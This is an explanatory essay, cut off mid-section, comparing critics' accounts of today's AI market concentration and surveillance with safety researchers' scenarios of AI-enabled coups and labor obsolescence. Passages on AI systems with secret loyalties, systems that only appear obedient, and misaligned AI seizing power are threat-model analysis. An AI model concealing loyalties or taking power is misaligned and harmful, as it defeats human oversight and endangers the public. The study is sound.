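# Does today's concentration of AI power predict what transformative AI would bring?

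## Two accounts of how AI concentrates power

Power concentration is a shift of control over wealth, force, information or government into fewer hands. Two groups of writers connect it with artificial intelligence (AI). One group studies today's AI industry, in which a few companies own the computing equipment and the routes to customers, while employers and governments use the products to watch people and worsen the terms of work. The other group studies AI far more capable than today's. Its members fear, above all, that a few people could seize a state by using AI systems in place of soldiers and officials, and that people might no longer be able to earn a living by working.

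The two accounts use similar terms, so readers can easily take the fears about the future for a continuation of the complaints about the present. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, listed the key players in the market as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Anyone who concludes from this concentration that a coup or a workless economy is coming is extrapolating, which means inferring that a mechanism seen today will keep working, and lead to a given outcome, when AI is far more capable. Some extrapolations are sound, but others fail because the thing that grows isn't what causes the harm.

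### What "far more capable" means

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, usually because it can do most of the work that people do. The definition covers any system with that effect, however it works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by ability, as AI that matches capable people across most cognitive tasks.

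That is only one definition of AGI, and people dispute it. Brennan and colleagues trace the term to 1997, when it distinguished broad machine intelligence from the "expert systems" of the day, which applied formal rules in one narrow field. Companies such as OpenAI took up the term again in the 2010s, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts using another definition, AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

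A system could meet one of these definitions but not the others. For example, it might do better research than any physicist but be unable to guard a building or stock a shelf. So we could know that somebody had built "AGI" and still not know whether a ruler could do without soldiers or an economy without workers.

### The critics

The critics of the AI industry focus on corporate power and reject or doubt claims about human extinction and superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people in every field). They include the AI Now Institute, which does policy research; the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; the linguist Emily Bender; and the sociologist Alex Hanna.

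*Artificial Power* gives their account at length, and it starts from a technical discovery. Around 2012 it became apparent that existing algorithms performed much better with more data and more compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. The large technology companies already had both, and they moved quickly to hire the talent and extend their lead. A newcomer can still become a frontier developer, one of those that train the most capable models of their time, but it depends on the large companies for computing and for a path to customers. When the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take the offer as a sign that even a famous start-up cannot reach people at scale without the infrastructure of the giants. (Whether advantages of scale push a market all the way to a single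 supplier, as the theory of natural monopoly predicts for some industries, is a further matter.)

Brennan and colleagues turn next to surveillance. Companies gather personal data and use it to set individual prices for groceries, car rides or housing. Governments bring AI into policing, welfare and immigration enforcement, often against people who cannot opt out or get a mistake corrected. Employers buy "productivity" tools that function only if software can follow the work, so jobs become more routine, more closely watched and more hierarchical. Brennan and colleagues mention workers losing their jobs to AI, but they focus more on jobs that get worse, with lower pay, less say and weaker protections.

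None of this requires very good AI. The harm occurs, the critics write, "whether or not the technology even works well." When a hiring filter misjudges applicants, the employer still controls the decision and the applicants still have nobody to argue with. The critics' account would therefore survive a complete halt in AI progress, but taken alone it explains little about what happens if progress continues. *Artificial Power* calls AGI a mythology, but grants in passing that if anyone did achieve it, power would concentrate further in the companies that already control data, compute and access to the market.

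Many critics go further and treat talk of superintelligence as one way the industry gains power. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused technology leaders of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said, meaning that an industry comes to shape the rules meant to restrain it. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic storyline is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a narrower argument. She accepts that AI raises real safety concerns, but separates these from extinction claims that she considers unsubstantiated, and points to established methods of risk assessment.

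The critics disagree among themselves, and the wider political left is even more sharply divided. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips objects to fellow leftists who dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that flatters the industry by exaggerating what its products can do. Phillips thinks the dangers are real and wants organized labor and state regulation to confront them together. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas reject as a caricature the familiar picture of two hostile camps, one worried about present harms and the other about future catastrophe. The camps overlap and disagree internally, and neither trusts technology companies to take their responsibilities seriously.

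### The safety researchers

AI safety researchers study extreme outcomes of advanced AI, but only a small part of the field works on people using AI to take power. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar counted a few dozen people working on this at a handful of organizations.

Their argument begins with the fact that no ruler so far has governed alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that even dictators rely on others. They need soldiers to use force, civil servants to administer the state, and a broad workforce to run the economy. Other large undertakings also depend on many people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Because leaders have to pay, persuade or frighten so many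 people, those people have some power over them.

Sufficiently advanced AI could end the need for human supporters. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI instead of people. According to Forethought, the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. It says the danger comes from AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to capabilities nobody else can match. A coup could also grow out of backsliding, in which a government's own leaders remove the checks on their power. Once the new rulers took over, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' work. The rulers could eventually replace even the allies who had helped them.

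The other main scenario, the full obsolescence of labor, could concentrate power without a plot. Machines do every job for less than a person needs to live on, except jobs that law or preference reserves for people. Income then flows to the owners of capital. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies also loses one of its selfish reasons for keeping citizens healthy, educated and content. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an America that still holds elections. Voters get richer and choose the candidate who offers the best material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Most people go along with this arrangement because they are comfortable. *Artificial Power* also warns of "tech oligarchy", but in its account the public grows poorer and more insecure.

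80,000 Hours calls power concentration extreme when a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world today is a long way from that. According to its profile, three men hold fortunes that add up to roughly $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people have no free and fair elections where they live, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's output and no company earns as much as 1%. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would not meet this definition, though it could be a large step towards extreme concentration.

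*AI-Enabled Coups* states that its scenario requires capabilities far beyond those of April 2025, when the paper came out: AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Hadshar's profile acknowledges that power might stay distributed, because AI might not become that powerful, rival developers might keep pace with one another, or voters, courts and the press might successfully defend their position. Unlike the critics' account, the safety researchers' account would therefore explain little if AI stopped improving.

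### Obedient AI and disobedient AI

Both scenarios normally assume AI that does what its operators want, and in a coup the danger lies in who those operators are. This assumption separates them from an AI takeover, the best-known fear in AI safety, in which misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend) seizes power for itself. 80,000 Hours ranks takeover as the most pressing problem and treats human power grabs as a separate one, but notes that some of the same dynamics could produce either.

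The risks of a coup and an AI takeover are not entirely separate. Forethought holds that the risk of a coup exists whether or not anyone solves alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A plotter might seize power with AI systems that only appear obedient, then lose it to them. Although misalignment makes a takeover more likely, it can make a coup less likely when it is visible, because someone who suspects that an AI army might turn on its commander has good reason not to raise one.

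Bristow and colleagues identify the probability of uncontrollable AI as one of the root disagreements between safety researchers and their opponents. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build it, while their opponents consider the chance negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. Even if the opponents are right, the question of human power grabs remains, because people could stage a coup with AI that obeys them. Franzen (2026) takes this position in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worrying less about AI killing humanity than about some people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

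A critic's reasons for rejecting AI takeover matter as much as the conclusion. The objection that software has no desires of its own doesn't count against an AI-enabled coup, where the desires belong to a general or a president. If AI will never be competent enough to take over, though, that also counts against coups and the obsolescence of labor. Many critics do doubt that AGI is achievable, and that doubt matters far more to this dispute than any view about machine motives.

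### Three relations between a present mechanism and a later outcome

A mechanism at work today can lead to a later outcome simply by growing. With an unpaid credit-card balance, for example, interest adds to the debt, the larger debt accrues more interest, and a household that changes nothing ends up insolvent. In such cases, present figures are good evidence about the future, and the trend gives a rough idea of how soon the outcome will arrive.

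Alternatively, the mechanism is a precondition, and the outcome needs a further step. A spare key makes it much easier for a neighbor to rob a house, but the neighbor still has to decide to steal. The chance of the outcome is the chance that the precondition holds multiplied by the chance of the further step once it does. If one key-holder in a thousand becomes a thief, a neighbor who certainly has the key poses a risk of one in a thousand, and giving that neighbor a second key doesn't change the risk. Judging this kind of danger requires studying who would take the further step, what else they would need, and who could stop them.

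In the remaining case, the outcome has a different cause, and the present mechanism may even weaken before the outcome arrives. A farmer might, for example, overwork a horse, then buy a tractor and send the horse to slaughter. The horse fares badly both times, but the farmer overworked it because the farm depended on it, and the tractor ended that dependence. Overwork was not an early stage of replacement, and it stopped when the tractor came. Someone who tried to predict the arrival of tractors from the exhaustion of horses would be watching the wrong thing, and might be reassured when the horses began to get more rest, even though they were about to be replaced.

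The same mechanism can lead directly to one outcome and have little to do with another. Its relation to an outcome can also change along the way. For example, a debt grows automatically until a bank has to decide whether to take the house.

### Four questions for each mechanism

Which relation holds is a factual question that needs separate answers for market control, surveillance and pressure on labor. Four further questions help answer it.

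1. What drives the mechanism? A company may squeeze its workers because it needs their output at a lower price, or a state may watch its citizens because it fears what they could do together. A motive that depends on needing or fearing people may not outlast the need or the fear.

2. What holds it back today? Some restraints are legal: the Department of Justice has proved in court that Google maintains an illegal monopoly in search. Some are financial, and Brennan and colleagues believed in 2025 that the AI boom was a bubble, which would make the companies' power less secure than it looked. Others lie in the people whose cooperation a plan requires, since they can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

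3. Would more capable AI remove that restraint? A soldier's refusal counts for less once a machine can take the soldier's place. A court order does not lose its force merely because AI gets better at research or at writing code. It might lose it if the defendant controlled the machines that had to carry the order out.

4. What evidence would show it? The evidence has to be something that people could observe before the outcome arrives, and it has to look different if the mechanism leads somewhere else. Rising revenue at AI companies fails this test as a sign of a coming coup, because revenue would rise just as well in a future where AI sells briskly and nobody seizes anything.

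## Market control: from a few large developers to one dominant one

Of the mechanisms the critics describe, market control seems the most likely to become extreme just by continuing to grow. If the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising, fewer companies will be able to pay it, and eventually perhaps only one. The core of this argument is sound, but the cost of catching up also keeps falling, which has so far kept several developers close together. Even if one company dominated the market, it would still be some way from having the power to govern.

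### How spending on scale becomes control

A company that improves its AI models by scaling them up takes on high fixed costs. It pays for chips, data and researchers before it has any customers, and then each extra customer costs relatively little. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could, because each additional firm has to repeat the upfront spending. Forethought sees many features of a natural monopoly in frontier AI. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) also find economies of scope, meaning that one outlay supports many products. The same model can write code, answer customers and summarize documents.

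Companies that can't afford data centers rent them from companies that can. According to Brennan and colleagues, Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing at a fraction of the usual price. In return, OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and to give Microsoft a share of its future revenue, 20 percent under the 2025 terms. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, promised a way around such arrangements, but when it went public, its filings showed that it was deep in debt and depended almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft. Large companies also have an advantage in distribution. Google can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses Google Search, while a start-up has to find its own users.

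Size then attracts political help, which makes further growth cheaper for companies that are already large. In 2025 seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) points out that the fate of AI therefore affects the whole stock market, which gives a government reason to prevent a collapse. The companies also present AI as a race against China, which makes their requests for subsidies or lighter rules a matter of national security. The US Department of Energy identified sixteen federal sites for data centers. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required documentation and reviews from the largest developers, after much of the industry fought it. Households pay for some of the support too. Brennan and colleagues report that six rate increases in under two years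 raised electricity bills in Georgia by 37 percent, which they attribute to demand from data centers.

Voters and local officials can still interrupt the cycle. In October 2026, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centers, according to the AI Now Institute.

### How many developers can the market support?

If all AI developers together take in revenue R a year and keep a fraction m of it after the cost of serving customers, their combined gross profit is mR. That profit must cover their fixed costs, so if each developer has to spend F a year to stay at the frontier, about mR/F of them can survive.

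If revenue (R) is $100 billion, the gross margin (m) is one half and each developer must spend $10 billion on development (F), the market supports five developers. Suppose F then grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, which is Forethought's figure for development costs at the frontier, and R doubles each year. After three years, revenue is $800 billion and gross profit is $400 billion, but each developer must spend $156 billion, so the market supports only about 2.6 developers. That number shrinks by a fifth each year and falls below two in the fifth year.

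If revenue had tripled each year instead, the number would have risen from five to more than eight. So large bills lead to concentration only if they grow faster than the profits that pay for them.

The formula also treats two things as fixed that the companies can influence. One is the margin, m. Korinek and Vipra describe a market in late 2024 that was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. With m near zero, the formula implies that no developer survives. In practice, investors and rich parent companies covered the losses, and if some developers did drop out, the rest could raise prices and stay. The other is F, the cost of staying at the frontier, which depends on what rivals spend rather than on a fixed engineering requirement. If money became scarce for all the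 developers at once, they could all spend less and remain level. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the pressure on the market, but not when a monopoly would arrive.

User data might tip the market towards a single developer even if costs did not. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a feedback loop in which use improves the product and a better product attracts more use. When developers trained mainly on a fixed stock of public text, having more customers brought little technical advantage. As they come to rely on users' feedback and synthetic data, the advantage grows, and beyond a threshold the model predicts a natural monopoly. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that because anyone can copy information, competition drives its price towards zero, so only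 actors large enough to exploit it privately can profit from producing it. The paper calls the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or even one, hold financial, informational and market power. Both arguments are theoretical, and as of 2026 the market has not tipped in the way they describe.

### Why followers keep catching up

Matching last year's best model costs far less than building this year's, because better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Forethought used a 2023 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this requirement falls threefold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later opinion essay in Epoch's newsletter, gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found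 a two- to sixfold yearly reduction. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be sixtyfold, counting only the model that reached each level with the least compute.

These rates give a rough idea of how long a poorer rival has to wait to match the leader's present model. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match it once the compute required has fallen tenfold. That takes a little over two years if the requirement falls threefold a year, one year if it falls tenfold, and about seven months if it falls fiftyfold. The wait is shorter if the follower's budget grows.

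Something like this happened between GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later. The two models score nearly the same on the Epoch AI index of general capability, 150 for GPT-5 and 148 for Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one eleventh as much training compute as OpenAI, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

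By then, Moonshot had almost reached OpenAI's August level, but OpenAI had since improved. Falling costs therefore keep followers in the market but don't necessarily let them catch up. Some followers also depend on access to the leader's models, whether or not the leader consents. One cheap way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brennan and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek is widely believed to have done this with OpenAI's o1. A leader could prevent this by no longer offering its best model to the public.

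### The market in late 2026

Frontier AI has more leading developers than a natural monopoly would. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the computing power that five frontier developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's share of the total was a little over a quarter, but the figures are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have used more.

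Their models are also close in capability. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though Claude led in software engineering. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities is wider, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on, compared with four to six months on public ones.

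Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese owners had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, which largely supports the critics' view that famous start-ups rent their compute from older tech giants. But much of the world's AI compute does other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of it, though their share was rising.

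Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares concentration across the whole supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Market | Largest share | Index |
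|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The figure for models probably understates concentration because it comes from OpenRouter, a service for customers who switch between models, and leaves out the many people who use ChatGPT directly. Even so, AI's monopolies today are among chip suppliers in Taiwan and the Netherlands rather than model developers in San Francisco. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print chips, has no competitor, yet governments decide where it may sell them, so a firm can completely control an essential market and still have very little control over a state.

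In 2025 Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon, that the industry was a bubble, and that demand was slight. The claim about demand now looks wrong. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clawdbytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

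The bubble is harder to rule out, since revenue isn't profit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was growing fourfold a year. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year. Such commitments are much like debts, because they must be paid even if there are too few customers. Investors who finance too much construction too soon can be ruined even if the technology is useful.

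A crash might not weaken the strongest companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn money from search, software, shopping and advertising, and could carry on while developers that depend on outside investors ran out of cash. Brennan and colleagues think these giants win whichever way the boom ends. They expect the same if models become interchangeable, because companies that already have the clouds and the customers can use cheap models to sell their other products. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) instead predicts a market more like the electricity grid, with many suppliers, low prices and most of the value going to users. Models become cheap in both forecasts, but the forecasts differ on whether the giants or users gain most. The giants' rising share of compute supports Brennan and colleagues' view, at least for now.

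### When a lead of months becomes decisive

Nothing described so far would give one company abilities that nobody else can match. The critics' account explains that outcome only if we add a mechanism that safety researchers describe, in which AI speeds up AI research.

Such a feedback loop could run on software alone. Suppose AI systems do all the work of AI researchers on a fixed number of chips. If they make the systems twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers to look for the next improvement. But improvements also get harder to find. The outcome depends on the returns to research, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if this number is above one, because each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last, and slows if it is below one. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates fall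 on both sides of one.

In an estimate that Forethought cites, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, gives a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, software improvements alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from ChatGPT. Progress would be nine times as fast as it is now. A rival four months behind, as the best open-weight models are today, would therefore trail by the equivalent of three years of progress at recent rates.

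The 40 percent estimate assumes full automation, so the overall chance is lower. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of full automation in the next decade would halve the estimate to 20 percent. AI had not reached full automation by November 2026, when Epoch AI tested six models, including the best available, on its own staff's work and none met its standard for employees.

The most telling objection is that algorithmic progress depends on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of this progress came from a few ideas whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, rather than from a stream of inventions. In one comparison that Epoch AI draws from the paper, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Researchers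 with a fixed stock of chips could not get gains of this kind, however clever they were. They would also struggle to find such ideas because, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, learning how an idea behaves at different scales requires enough chips to test it at those scales.

The objection also has weaknesses. The paper extrapolates its conclusions to training runs about 100,000 times larger than the largest in the experiments. Models also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which fits better with improvements in data. Some earlier analyses assumed efficiency rises threefold a year. If the true rate is nearer tenfold, the returns to research are higher than they calculated and a runaway loop is more likely. The Epoch AI essay leaves open which correction is larger, and the evidence doesn't support a firmer answer.

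How well today's market shares predict the outcome depends on the same dispute. If progress needs ever more chips, a runaway loop is less likely, but the companies that own the chips will probably lead whatever acceleration there is, and the critics' description of the industry is a good guide to who ends up ahead. If software alone is enough, a sudden lead is more likely, and concentration would be most extreme. Today's market shares predict this scenario least well, because the lead could go to whichever developer automates its research first, perhaps one that rents all its hardware.

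Such a lead need not last either. A rival four months behind can automate its own research four months later, and if the leader's progress has slowed by then, the gap closes. Forethought lists ways the leader could prevent this: buying up more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors, sabotaging their training runs, or keeping its best systems to itself so that rivals can't distill them. These are all choices, and a court or government could forbid most of them, so at this point market control is a precondition that somebody would have to exploit rather than a trend that continues by itself.

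### Outgrowing the state

A leader might instead become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. No company today produces as much as 1 percent of the world's output. If one did, and its output doubled every year while the rest of the world's grew by 3 percent, it would produce more than half of the total in about seven years. A country that started with a quarter and grew at the same rate would get there in less than two years.

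Growth like that would require physical production as well as good software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that industry would probably then expand explosively. In this expansion, robots would build factories that make more robots, so the supply of human workers would no longer limit production.

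This path is far more plausible for a country than for a company, because a country can outgrow its rivals without their permission, while a company depends on a state that can tax it, break it up or take it over. A growing company needs that state to provide land, permits, power lines and courts that recognize its property. New power plants in the United States typically wait about five years for a connection to the grid, according to Akimitsu. Foreign suppliers can also hold a company back. A rich company can outbid others for scarce machines, but it can't buy them from ASML if ASML's government forbids the sale. To outgrow its own state, a company would need officials to stand aside for years while its power became obvious. They might do that if they depended on its AI systems for advice or defense, or if it had bought their support, but then the company would owe its dominance as much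 to political influence as to its growth rate.

### Companies or governments?

Whether one AI project will become dominant is therefore a separate question from whether a company or a government would control it. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was a first test of which side has more power.

Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web,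 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

The government has a serious case. Americans elect the people who command their armed forces, and an unelected supplier that can forbid particular operations makes decisions that otherwise belong to Congress, the president and the courts. The supplier might also alter a model that soldiers rely on, and the appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic also has a serious case. A company may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers dangerous, and the government can buy elsewhere without labeling the company a threat. Existing law may also be a poor guide to what is safe, since lawmakers wrote much of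 it before software could carry out surveillance or targeting.

Safety researchers have reason to sympathize with both, because limits that a private company enforces can restrain a president but can also give ill-intentioned executives power over the army. Forethought recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in their government contracts, and it counts technically enforced terms among the few safeguards that a leader could not remove alone. But it also warns that a developer's executives might build secret loyalties into the systems they sell to the military, which is a more extreme version of the danger the court accepted.

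The government mostly won the dispute. Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, could not make the Pentagon accept two conditions and was penalized for asking. The Pentagon's win was limited, though, because the designation it used to penalize Anthropic did not give the military an unrestricted version of Claude.

The Pentagon could manage without one developer because several sell models of similar quality. If one company's AI were years ahead of the rest, losing it would do the Pentagon far more harm, and the company could bargain much harder. The government would also have a stronger motive to take the company over, so it might not stay private for long. A US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and Forethought lists this kind of centralization among the reasons to expect fewer frontier projects.

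## Surveillance: from watching people to ruling without their cooperation

A government does not need to control a leading AI developer to gain power from AI. Watching a whole population used to take a huge staff, and software now does much of that work for very little money. This makes a government that is already in power harder to remove. But people still have to make the arrests, so surveillance alone doesn't end a ruler's dependence on police, soldiers and officials.

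### From collecting data to enforcing

Surveillance that controls people has five stages. The state collects data, identifies the people in it, interprets what they are doing, chooses targets, and enforces its decisions, for example by arresting someone or stopping a benefit.

Collecting data on people became cheap before modern AI, because phones, bank cards and cameras routinely produce records. The main remaining limits are encryption, which can hide a message even from the company that carries it, and laws that keep one agency's files from another. Facial recognition has since made identifying people cheap as well. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contract in which a city police department in northeastern China ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

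Interpretation is the latest stage to require little human labor, since language models can read and summarize messages. Software can also rank possible targets, though somebody still has to decide whom the state counts as an enemy. AI has changed enforcement least. According to Brennan and colleagues, the acting head of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted deportations to run like "Amazon Prime for human beings" and hoped AI would help fill the airplanes. But agents still have to find each person, detain them and put them on the plane.

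### The Stasi's readers and a language model

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, shows how many people the earlier stages once required. It had about 91,000 full-time staff in October 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants, according to *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from Germany's federal archives (Bundesarchiv). The Soviet KGB had one for almost 600. The Stasi also had 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the BStU, the agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number, for a country of 16 million. Staff and informers together made up about one person in 57.

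Even the Stasi could not read everything. Its mail department employed just over 500 people in Berlin and about three times as many in the districts. According to an internal Stasi thesis, one reader in the 1970s processed about 800 letters a day, which the Bundesarchiv finds hard to believe as a regular workload. By the late 1980s the Stasi could have tapped up to 4,000 domestic phone calls at once, but had far too few people to analyze them.

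If we generously assume that all 2,000 or so mail staff did nothing but read, at 800 letters a day each, they would read 1.6 million letters a day. Developers charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. If each letter, with brief instructions, comes to 500 tokens and the model answers in 50, reading a day's letters would take 800 million tokens of input and 80 million of output.

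A modern state might instead want to read what everyone writes. The estimate for this task assumes 2,500 tokens of input a day for each of 16 million people, enough for well over a thousand words of messages, and 100 tokens for a short report on each person. The table gives the cost of both tasks at commercial prices.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | The Stasi's letters, per day | Everyone's messages, per year |
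|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 | $134 | $2.2 million |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $900 | $13 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $4,800 | $70 million |

The programmer Simon Willison reported DeepSeek's price in April 2026. The price of Gemini 3.7 Flash is introductory, and Google Cloud will double it in January 2027. Argon is a stronger model at Google Cloud's regular price. At $13 million a year, reading everyone's messages would cost about as much as employing 130 officials at $100,000 each. The bill would be several times higher if the model reasoned at length about each person, but it would still be small for a government.

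A developer can do little to prevent this by refusing to sell its model for surveillance. DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* notes, so a state could run it on its own chips. The limits on mass surveillance that Anthropic sought in its dispute with the Pentagon would restrain a government more if surveillance required one of the best models.

The calculation covers only interpretation, not enforcement. It also assumes that people keep writing what they think. The Stasi put informers at pub tables and family parties because East Germans hid opinions they could be punished for. People who know that software reads every message will hide their opinions too. Informers also harassed individuals and steered opposition groups from within, which reading messages can't replace.

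Automated reading can even create more work for the enforcers. If the model wrongly flags one person in a thousand each day, it adds 16,000 innocent people to the list. Each of the Stasi's 91,000 employees would have more than one new false suspect to investigate every week. Better models would make fewer mistakes and could do some of the checking, but the state would still need people to question and arrest suspects.

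Still, the Stasi was limited by the size of its staff, and today's AI would have let it watch far more people without hiring anyone. According to the Bundesarchiv, only a relatively small part of its staff dealt with dissidents, critical writers and churches, while mass surveillance and the resulting paperwork took up more and more people. After 1983 the Stasi could hardly grow, because the state was running out of money.

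### Does watching people keep them quiet?

The most careful evidence comes from China. Beraja and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. This let them compare unrest in each prefecture, a unit of local government, with its police agencies' purchases of facial recognition, quarter by quarter.

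Unrest led to more purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests officials were reacting to it. But some other local change might have caused both, so the researchers also looked at unrest they could trace to the weather. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, the weather in a prefecture affected whether people there protested too. Unrest of this kind led to a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

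It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings protests, and found that it brought fewer where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools didn't have this effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run prefectures buying more technology and also having less unrest.

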